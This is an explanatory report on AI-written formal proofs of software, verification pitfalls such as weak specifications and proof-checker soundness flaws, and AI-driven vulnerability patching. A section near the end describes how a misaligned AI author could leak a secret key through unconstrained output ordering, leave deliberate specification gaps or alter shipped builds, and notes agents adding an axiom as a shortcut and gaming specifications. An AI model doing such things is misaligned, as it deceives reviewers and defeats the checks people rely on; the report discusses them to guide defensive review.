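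The agents ran in Claude Code and worked in the Rocq proof assistant. The finished development has about 1.6 million lines and covers the compiled kernel's 8,725 RISC-V instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In one place the C code divides a number by 360, and the proof had to show that the faster operations the compiler substituted are correct. The compiled code shifts the bits to divide by 8, then multiplies by a constant *M*, chosen so that 45 × *M* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. Since the number is always a multiple of 360, say 360*k*, the shift gives 45*k* and the multiplication gives *k* in 64-bit arithmetic.

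The main theorem says, in words:

> In every possible run of the modelled machine, the console shows only output that the specification allows for what the user has typed, however the machine's cores, devices, interrupts and power cuts interleave.

The specification covers a few commands and ways of combining them:

| What the user does | What the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| Types `echo hello world` | `hello world`, or one of the listed errors, such as failing to start the command |
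| Saves a word in a file, restarts the machine and prints the file | The same word, or a listed error |
| Runs an unverified program in the sandbox | Any output until the next restart, but the program can change only files that were already open to it |
| Overwrites the program that reads commands | Any output, even after a restart, but the kernel still works correctly |

The kernel maintains its invariants no matter which programs run, so no program can corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent even if the power fails at any moment. The proof also rules out buffer overflows and use-after-free errors in the kernel, as well as many logic errors that safe Rust would allow.

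#### How the proof handles several cores

The cores can interleave their work in far too many ways to examine one by one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof owns certain pieces of memory, much as a function in Rust can hold the only reference that may change a value. Consider a counter that several cores share:

```c
acquire(&lk);     /* wait for the lock, then take it */
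count++;
release(&lk);
```

The processor may carry out `count++` in three steps: read the number, add 1 and write it back. Without the lock, two cores could both read 7 and both write 8, which loses one addition. In the proof, the lock owns `count` while the lock is free. `acquire` passes ownership to the function, and `release` returns it. No other part of the proof may use `count` between those two calls, so the proof can treat the three steps as if nothing else were running.

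The same rule exposed a bug. A function that cleans up after a finished process changed the record of the process's parent while holding the wrong lock. The agents couldn't complete the proof because the function didn't own that record.

The project found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the text-search program `grep`. It also found one in the official RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean. Some of the kernel bugs could have caused serious trouble. For example, a program that created too many links to one file could crash the kernel. The kernel also failed to clear old instructions from the processor's cache, so a new program might have run leftover code from an earlier one.

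#### What the people did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail and typed 6,058 prompts, which together were about three times as long as their paper. Half the prompts had 13 words or fewer, such as a request to finish one function's proof. The long ones usually told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

Agents were poor at finding abstractions on their own. In the file system, they first specified every function by its effect on the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the work stalled. The researchers made them write the specifications in terms of files and directories instead, and the agents then finished the proofs. People also had to decide which function owned which shared data. The agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification and ownership rules.

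#### What the theorem omits

The theorem restricts what the system may print, but doesn't guarantee that it will print anything. A kernel that froze would satisfy it, although anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. The kernel may also stop itself when it runs out of certain resources. A proof of progress would have to show that every process eventually gets to run.

The theorem doesn't cover information leaks either, so one process might learn another's secrets. seL4's confidentiality theorem goes further here.

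The result also depends on the hardware model. In the model, one core's writes can reach other cores late, but not in every way the RISC-V standard allows. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their model with an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor design, and found 35 discrepancies. In the most serious one, their model carried out disk requests in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and the proof. Some differences remain, for example in how the processor caches address translations.

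Few people could read all 1.6 million lines, but to understand the main theorem they only need to read its definitions, which take up 4,627 lines plus about 21,000 for the processor model.

### What the ratios imply for Linux

The development has 1,597,440 lines of Rocq, or about 240 for every line of the kernel. Part of that total covers other things:

| What the count includes | Lines of Rocq | Per line of kernel code |
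|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| Everything except files that tools generated | 1,266,274 | 190 |
| Only the written part about the xv6 kernel | 724,667 | 109 |

Even the lowest ratio is nearly five times the 23 lines of proof per line of C that seL4 needed in 2009. The xv6 proof covers individual instructions, several cores, and devices that write directly to memory. The agents also spelled out many steps that a person would have left to automation, because this made the proof faster to check. An agent later ported the work to Lean in about half as many lines.

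At 6,657 lines in 102 days, the team verified about 65 lines of kernel code a day. If Linux has 40 million lines, the same rates would give:

| | xv6 | Linux at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 6,657 lines | 40 million lines |
| Proof | 1.6 million lines | 9.6 billion lines |
| Work for one such team | 102 days | about 1,700 years |
| One check of the whole proof on a 24-core machine | 81 minutes | about 11 months |

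About 1,700 teams could finish in a year, but only if they could divide the work perfectly. The model subscriptions for xv6 cost less than $3,000, which would scale to about $18 million for Linux. Anyone paying by use would probably pay far more, because the agents processed 174 billion input tokens (pieces of text) for xv6. At a hypothetical price of $0.50 per million tokens, the input alone would have cost about $87,000 for xv6 and over $500 million for Linux.

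These estimates could be too high. The 102 days include time spent building a framework that other projects could reuse and proving several user programs. Much of Linux is drivers, and any one computer needs only a few of them. Better models would also speed up the work.

They could also be far too low. xv6 is a tidy system written for students, while Linux supports many more kinds of processor and device, each of which would need an accurate model. In the research Heiser cites, effort grew with the square of the specification's size. If that held for Linux, and the specification grew in proportion to the code, one team would need about ten million years instead of 1,700. A single 10,000-line component is a more realistic target and would take about five months at xv6's rate.

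### Signal and 123 open-source libraries

In April 2026 Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced Signal Shot. The project aims to verify both Signal's protocol, the rules its apps follow to encrypt messages, and the Rust code that implements those rules. More than 100 million people use Signal, according to de Moura. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the project as a challenge to the wider community. The project's tools include Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean, and libraries of existing mathematics and computer science (Lean FRO, 2026).

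*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar process for other cryptographic code. One tool converts the production Rust into Lean, specification libraries define what the code should compute, and AI provers work on proofs that the converted code meets the specification. Rust's ownership rules help because they exclude much of the aliasing that makes C hard to reason about.

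Signal already had some verified code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs for the core of a new component meant to resist quantum computers. The proofs run on every code change and flag errors such as possible panics. At the time, Cryspen thought verifying the full codebase was still some way off.

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof. These verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, but a phone running Signal also depends on much other code, including its operating system.

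Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which Zeldovich coauthored, describes a broader project. Working with Theorem, a formal-methods company, Anthropic had Claude prove that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries has certain security properties. The project also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. The 180 million lines average nearly 1.5 million per library, about as much as the whole xv6 development.

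This is the best evidence so far that AI can verify ordinary software in bulk, because volunteers wrote many such libraries without proof in mind. However, a security property is narrower than full correctness, so a library could be free of the errors the property forbids and still give wrong answers.

### Where the time goes now

In Tegmark's slides, people write the specifications and agents write the proofs, which Lean checks. People also check the proofs for readability, speed and ease of maintenance. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and abstractions because proofs have become easier to produce. In their example, an Anthropic engineer had a Claude model formalise one of the company's developer tools. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes but didn't establish that the tool was correct.

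Choosing a specification takes judgement because a proof can succeed for the wrong reason. Near the end of the xv6 work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that every part was finished. It replied that the proof of crash safety was unfinished. The theorem assumed a fresh disk after every restart, so it could not show that files survive a power cut. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but neither researcher had read that far.

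Invariants are slow to design because a weak one may look adequate until a later proof requires a stronger one. While proving the theorem about `echo`, the team repeatedly had to strengthen the specifications of system calls. Each attempt took about an hour and often revealed only one problem. On harder tasks, agents sometimes kept adding theorems for days without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then discarded the work and restarted with a more precise goal, and in three cases they needed three attempts.

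Having other agents review the design helped. One agent had spent about two days revising a plan for the part of the kernel that keeps disk data in memory. Two reviewing agents then exchanged drafts with it about ten times in a few hours, and the first agent finished the proof about two hours later.

Updating a proof after a small code change now takes much less work. Any edit to xv6 can move instructions and addresses throughout the compiled kernel, which breaks many proofs. The team adapted the proof to a new version of the source code 26 times. The 25 updates they could measure took a median of 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and 39.5 hours in total. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the new code contained an extra check, so its specification had to change too.

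Changes to the design still need close supervision. Agents wrote new specifications and proofs more easily than they revised existing ones, and they sometimes returned to the old design partway through a revision. Most of the measured updates were also small. A kernel in commercial use gains features and drivers all the time, and each can require new specifications and invariants as well as repaired proofs.

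## Judging a claim that a component is verified

People use the word "verified" for very different results. It can mean a proof that covers a whole kernel down to its machine instructions, as for xv6, or only that a tool accepted a program without having much to prove. Five questions help to tell these cases apart:

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which property does the proof establish? | The theorem itself, with an explanation in plain words |
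| Which code does it cover? | A list of verified and unverified files, including wrappers and code for particular processors |
| What does it assume? | The trusted computing base, such as the compiler, runtime and hardware |
| What checked the proof? | Logs of automated runs that check every proof whenever the code changes |
| Does it cover the program that customers run? | A way to rebuild the shipped file from the verified source |

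### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, a programmer could write:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];        // always returns an empty list
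}
```

The `ensures` line, called a postcondition, states what must be true when the program finishes. Dafny accepts this program, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The obvious repairs also leave gaps. For the input 3, 2, 2:

| The specification requires | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | an empty list |
| Also the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
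| Also that every input number appears | 2, 3, 3 |
| Also that each number appears as often as in the input | none, only 2, 2, 3 |

A mistake in the precondition, which states what the program may assume about its input, can be worse. *VerusEval* (2026) explains that any program satisfies a specification whose precondition can never be true.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of weakness exactly. A specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To prove strength, the tool calls the program twice with the same input and has Dafny prove, from the specification alone, that the results are equal. To prove weakness, it looks for a second program that meets the same specification but gives a different answer.

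They applied this to 3,910 programs from two benchmarks. In single-program files from one benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. One program was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returned 0 met this specification, although the right answer for the test ladder was 462. People had labelled the other benchmark by hand and were more accurate, but 20 of their 218 labels were wrong, including 19 that marked a weak specification as strong.

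The same thing has happened in larger systems. Silva and colleagues cite researchers who disabled the code that stops IronFleet, a verified distributed system, from carrying out a request twice. The altered system still passed verification. A payment system with this flaw could charge a customer twice.

A strong specification can still be wrong, such as one that allows only one output for a sort function but requires descending order when the list should be ascending. A specification can also be weak on purpose. The seL4 specification, for example, lets the scheduler pick any ready thread. Reviewers therefore have to ask whether each choice a specification leaves open is intentional.

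Published success rates can hide weak specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The method's prompt had not asked for one, so the mistake was to treat the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness. Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks. Incomplete specifications are the most likely reason, although errors in the translation to Rust could also cause such failures.

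### Where the proof of lean-zip ends

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. De Moura described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems is that compressing less than a gigabyte of data with the library and then decompressing it returns the original data.

The headline theorem about lean-zip would also be true of a library that left all data unchanged. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send a file made by other means. lean-zip is much better than this theorem requires, because it has further proofs about the compression format, but someone who had read only the theorem couldn't know that.

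*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to a Claude agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and found no memory errors in the verified code. This is probably due in large part to Lean's type system, which rules out most memory errors even in programs without theorems.

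The agent did find two flaws outside the proofs. The first was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This code read a size from the file and requested that much memory without checking the number. A 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes crashed the program.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*. A 64-bit processor drops any multiple of 2⁶⁴ from such a sum, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1:

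24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the processor stores as 23.

The program could then read an almost unlimited amount of data into a 23-byte buffer. This ordinary C buffer overflow affected every version of Lean at the time. The post compares the case to CompCert, a verified C compiler. Earlier fuzzing had found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

An attacker who knows that a component is verified will presumably start with the code the proof doesn't cover. In lean-zip, that code was the first to read an untrusted file, so leaving it unverified was a poor choice.

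### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen, the company that wrote verified code for Signal, also publishes libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, reported that libcrux could produce different keys and signatures from the same starting value on different computers. Some ARM processors lack instructions that speed up SHA-3, a function that libcrux uses throughout. On those processors, libcrux ran an unverified substitute that handled its inputs wrongly.

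*On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), by Symbolic Software, which sells security audits, criticised Cryspen for marketing libcrux as free of bugs and for not announcing this one. The paper also reported five other findings in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the program would reuse numbers that the encryption must use only once. In another, a verified decryption function correctly reported an error, but the unverified code around it crashed the program instead of passing the error on.

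Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that users must also trust the compilers and translation tools, and that libcrux was a young library still in pre-release. He had written the faulty substitute, and the machines he tested on never ran it. Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation to make the limits clearer.

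Bhargavan's best evidence comes from HACL\*, an older library with code in Firefox and Linux. It has about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, which is little more than 1% of the code. A useful proof should limit where bugs are likely to be, as it did here, so that reviewers know where to look.

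He also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

One error is simple enough to check by hand. ML-KEM shrinks numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *y*, the standard rounds 3329*y*/2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and rounding down:

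⌊(3329*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down, and the right number for the opposite operation. With *d* = 4 and *y* = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. With *y* = 0, the specification gives 104 instead of 0.

The Rust code used the right formula, so nobody could have proved that it met the incorrect specification, and a real attempt would have exposed the mistake. But the project's build settings made the proof assistant accept this module without checking its proof, while a status page listed the module as fully verified. The third error, a false claim that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single bit, survived in a similar way because the project skipped its slow proofs by default. Symbolic Software found no automated run that included them.

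These three errors do not contradict Bhargavan's statement about the code, because they did not make the Rust code give wrong answers. But the claim that the modules were verified does not hold, because no tool had checked their proofs. The companies also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them, and Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively and report vulnerabilities by email.

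*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, reports 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed greatly in how well they documented their scope and whether automated runs checked the proofs.

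A customer can test for both problems without being an expert in proofs. Proof assistants have commands that accept a statement without proof, such as `admit` in F\* and `sorry` in Lean, and a search of the source and build settings will find most of them. The customer can also run the specification itself on inputs with known answers, such as zero, which would have revealed the wrong constant.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

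The proof checker can also have a soundness flaw, an error that lets it accept a false statement. One such statement can be enough to make any claim provable, including the claim that a program is secure, because every claim follows from a contradiction.

Lean had several soundness flaws in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a 22 July fix for one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted it and reported no gaps. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the flaw on 28 July.

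skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, translates certain complicated data types into simpler ones. If a type had a parameter that none of its fields used, that parameter disappeared in the translation and the kernel never checked it. Lean normally catches such errors at an earlier stage. However, a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and one of these can send a definition straight to the kernel. The developers had a fix an hour after the report and released it the same day.

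Lean users can guard against such flaws by running a second, independently written checker. nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, checked the parameter that Lean's kernel missed. But Kumar's proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting a different flaw. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

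Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a thousand faulty proofs. If their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. This protects well against accidental errors, but someone who wants to cheat can search for a flaw in each checker and combine the flaws, as Kumar did. Each additional checker then makes cheating harder, but by much less than a factor of a thousand.

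The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness flaws that the August release fixed, including the two from July. Two of the five could also defeat comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user added an external checker. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI had become very good at finding such bugs, so he created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false statement if ordinary set theory is consistent. By December, a public collection contained 36 checkers.

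Lean can accept a false proof even when its kernel has no flaw. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a tiny fake proof that relied on a string function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Lean lets a proof use the results of compiled code, so the two answers produced a contradiction. Lean's editor marked the proof as finished, but the command that lists a theorem's axioms revealed an extra assumption that the compiled code was correct.

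The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI wrote in November 2026 shows how thorough checking can be. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the proof and obtained the same exported file. Two tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which experts had already reviewed. Several checkers then accepted the exported file, which contains no programs that could interfere with them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker, nanoda, needed only 28 minutes.

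The same checks would work for software, but the statement is harder to read. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines of Lean using Mathlib's definitions, whereas the definitions behind the xv6 theorem take thousands of lines.

### From the proof to the shipped program

Most proofs are about source code or a translation of it. If the translator makes a mistake, the proof covers a different program from the one that ships. libcrux's developers, for example, translate Rust into F\* with a tool called hax. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) later extended its criticism to hax.

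The compiler runs after the source code is proved and can undo some of the proof's benefits. Cryptographic programmers write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, so that an attacker can't learn the key by timing the code. Bhargavan warns that a sophisticated compiler can turn this into code whose timing depends on the key. Proofs about the compiled instructions exist for xv6 and for some versions of seL4. They address translation errors but don't cover timing.

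Even with a correct compiler, a customer needs to know that the shipped file came from the verified source. A reproducible build lets the customer check this. The developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as dates and folder names, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Sutherland checked the Riemann proof in a similar way, comparing 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. A match shows that nobody changed the program between source and release, but not that the compiler is correct, because a faulty compiler would give everyone the same faulty file.

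### When the author may be misaligned

Compilers and proof checkers reject code or proofs that break their rules, whoever wrote them, but they do not catch harmful behaviour that the rules and the specification allow.

Consider a program that sorts records by date. The specification says that the output must contain the same records in date order, but not what to do with two records from the same day. An honest programmer would hardly care. If the program can also read a secret key, a misaligned author could use the order of each such pair to send one bit of it. With 128 pairs, each from a different day, the output could reveal a 128-bit key and still be perfectly sorted. In general, a single output can carry up to

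log₂ |A(*x*)| bits,

where |A(*x*)| is the number of outputs that the specification allows. If the specification also requires records from the same day to keep their original order, only one output remains and the channel carries nothing. Freedom that is harmless with an honest author is therefore worth removing when the author is an untrusted AI.

The specification also has to limit what the program does besides returning a list. If it describes only the returned list, the program could still meet it while sending a copy over the network or leaking information through its timing. A sandbox can block network access, but timing is harder to control.

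Checking the AI's proof is also risky, because a Lean file can run programs on the reviewer's computer. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. It recommends checking them with a tool called comparator and names "unaligned AI" as a reason for the strictest checks. A person first writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. The tool then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, exports it, and confirms outside the sandbox that it proves exactly that statement, with its definitions unchanged, from permitted axioms.

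Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean unless someone asked it to. But agents have taken cruder shortcuts, such as the axiom that one added during the xv6 project, and they may start trying to exploit flaws in Lean unprompted as models improve. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a 2026 study, found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models exploit loopholes in their instructions more often.

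#### What people still have to read

When Anthropic had Claude formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and agents wrote everything else in eleven days. For software, people would have to write or closely read the whole specification, which can be long.

Errors in a specification are easy to overlook. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a model that had to specify pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. The model required only that the numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. This was presumably an honest mistake, but a gap left on purpose by a misaligned model would look the same.

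Reviewers can get help from tools they don't trust. An AI that claims a specification is too weak can supply a wrong program that meets the specification, and an input on which that program gives the wrong result. Anyone can check both with Dafny, as Silva and colleagues do. A dishonest AI could still hide a gap, so its failure to report one proves little.

Independent reimplementation should reveal where a team has misread the requirements. A second team writes its own program and specification from the same plain-language requirements, without seeing the first version. Differential fuzzing then compares the programs, and a proof can establish whether the two specifications allow the same outputs. This method works less well if both teams use the same AI model, because the two copies may misread the requirements in the same way or leave the same gap on purpose. Neither version will include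 a requirement that the customer forgot to state.

Reproducible builds matter more when AI agents also run the build servers. An agent could leave the reviewed source unchanged and add harmful code to the finished program. People who rebuild the program on computers the agent can't reach would notice that their file differs from the one it released.

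## Comparing the pace of redesign with patching and monitoring

A memory-safe or verified component protects nobody until it runs on the computers that attackers can reach. A patch has the same limitation, and monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alarms in time. Each approach takes several steps:

| Approach | Steps from decision to protection | How often defenders repeat them |
|---|---|---|
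| Redesign | Write, check, release, install | Once per component |
| Patching | Find, report, fix, install | Once per flaw |
| Monitoring | Deploy, tune, detect, respond | Deploy once, then detect and respond for every attack |

### How long a redesign takes

AI has made writing the new code much faster. Bun's team translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. At that pace, the 100 million lines that Bradley and Sastry want to translate would take

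100,000,000 ÷ 535,496 × 11 ≈ 2,050 team-days,

or about 103 days for 20 teams. This is optimistic, because Bun had an engineer who knew the code thoroughly and an excellent set of tests. But even if each line took five times as long, 20 teams would finish in about 17 months.

Testing and deploying new code can take longer than writing it. Bun's team merged the Rust code on 14 May 2026, and eight weeks later it was still available only in a test release. Google started fuzzing Chrome's new font library in June 2024, and nine months later Chrome still used the old one for fonts installed with the operating system. Ubuntu took another six months to replace the last three file commands. For proofs, though, the writing can still be the slow part. The MIT researchers needed 102 days for a kernel of 6,657 lines.

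A rewritten library also has to get into the programs that use it, and those programs then have to reach people's devices. Browsers and phones usually update themselves, but much industrial equipment gets new software only when its owner replaces the machine. If factory equipment lasts 20 years, as in the invented example used earlier, a rewrite would reach 5% of machines after one year and 25% after five. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with upgrading old systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

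Redesign is fastest when the same organisation writes the software and runs it. When Google replaced its GIF decoder, it only had to update its own servers. A cloud company could therefore protect millions of people with a rewrite much sooner than a maker of factory controllers, whose customers have to install the new software themselves.

### Project Glasswing

The largest test of AI-assisted patching so far began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to fix flaws before attackers had models that could find them as easily.

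The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of the thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen other problems at under $20,000.

Another flaw, found in the video library FFmpeg, had survived heavy testing. When FFmpeg decodes a frame, it keeps a table of which "slice" each block of the picture belongs to. Each entry can hold a number no higher than 65,535, which FFmpeg used to mean "no slice". The counter that numbered the slices had no such limit. An attacker could make a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, so that the last was number 65,535. The decoder would then treat an empty neighbouring position as part of that slice and write outside its memory.

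Nobody noticed the mistake because real videos have only a few slices per frame. It dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues thought the vulnerability would be hard to exploit. A Rust version could contain the same confusion over the value 65,535, but in safe code a bounds check would have stopped the invalid write.

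#### From finding to fixing

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November they were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
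| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Reporting has sped up a great deal. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects on 22 May, and by November there were 5,087 in 680 projects. But maintainers had patched only 12% of them, or about three a day since April. At that rate, the remaining reports would take four years to clear, even if no more arrived. Many are recent, so the rate may improve.

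People are the bottleneck at several points. Anthropic says human review limits its rate of reporting, and it has many confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. It has sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, which is faster but leaves more checking to them. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* says that a finding reduces risk only after maintainers accept it, merge a fix and release it, and other projects adopt the release. A flaw listed as "patched" in Anthropic's table has a released fix, but the software's users may still be running the old version.

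Outside assessments are less favorable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a narrower count than the 629. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is reasonable, since attackers could use them, but it prevents outsiders from checking how serious the flaws are.

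VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. This might be because most of the flaws are of little use to attackers or because defenders fixed the useful ones in time, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Some organisations have moved much faster. CyberScoop reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times the number in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also made many fixes in its own systems. Mozilla has paid security staff, controls its own releases and can update its users' browsers automatically, advantages that a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings lacks.

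Of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's page, 65 (68%) are for reading or writing out of bounds or using freed memory. That is close to Microsoft's widely cited figure of about 70%, but it isn't independent confirmation, since Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easy to verify. It does mean that maintainers are spending much of their scarce time on flaws that switching to a memory-safe language would mostly remove.

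#### How much better was the model?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, the input or program that uses the flaw. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

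The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but they were also spending far more on searching for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, which several AI tools had already searched, but four were false alarms and the other was low-severity.

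Better exploit-building helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgent it is, which saves some human review. However, it also helps attackers exploit the many flaws that are public but unpatched. Epoch AI concluded that if this ability became widely available, defenders would need to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

### How long patches take to arrive

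*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the best data on the last step. Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, tracked over a billion instances of flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, where an instance is one flaw on one machine.

| | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% (2024) | 35% |
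| Total instances | 68.7 million (four years earlier) | 527.3 million |
| Instances patched before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% (2024) | 12.1% |

Organisations had more instances to close, but the median time to close one stayed at nine days. About 9% of instances, or some 47 million, had no realistic prospect of a patch. Qualys sells the automated patching it recommends, but the trend in the data does not depend on whether that is the right remedy.

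These shares matter more when an attacker can try many machines. If owners patched each machine independently, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 99% chance of finding an unpatched one after 28 days, and a 61% chance even when only the 9% remained unpatched. Companies usually patch their machines together, so the true figures would be lower for well-run companies and higher for those that neglect patching.

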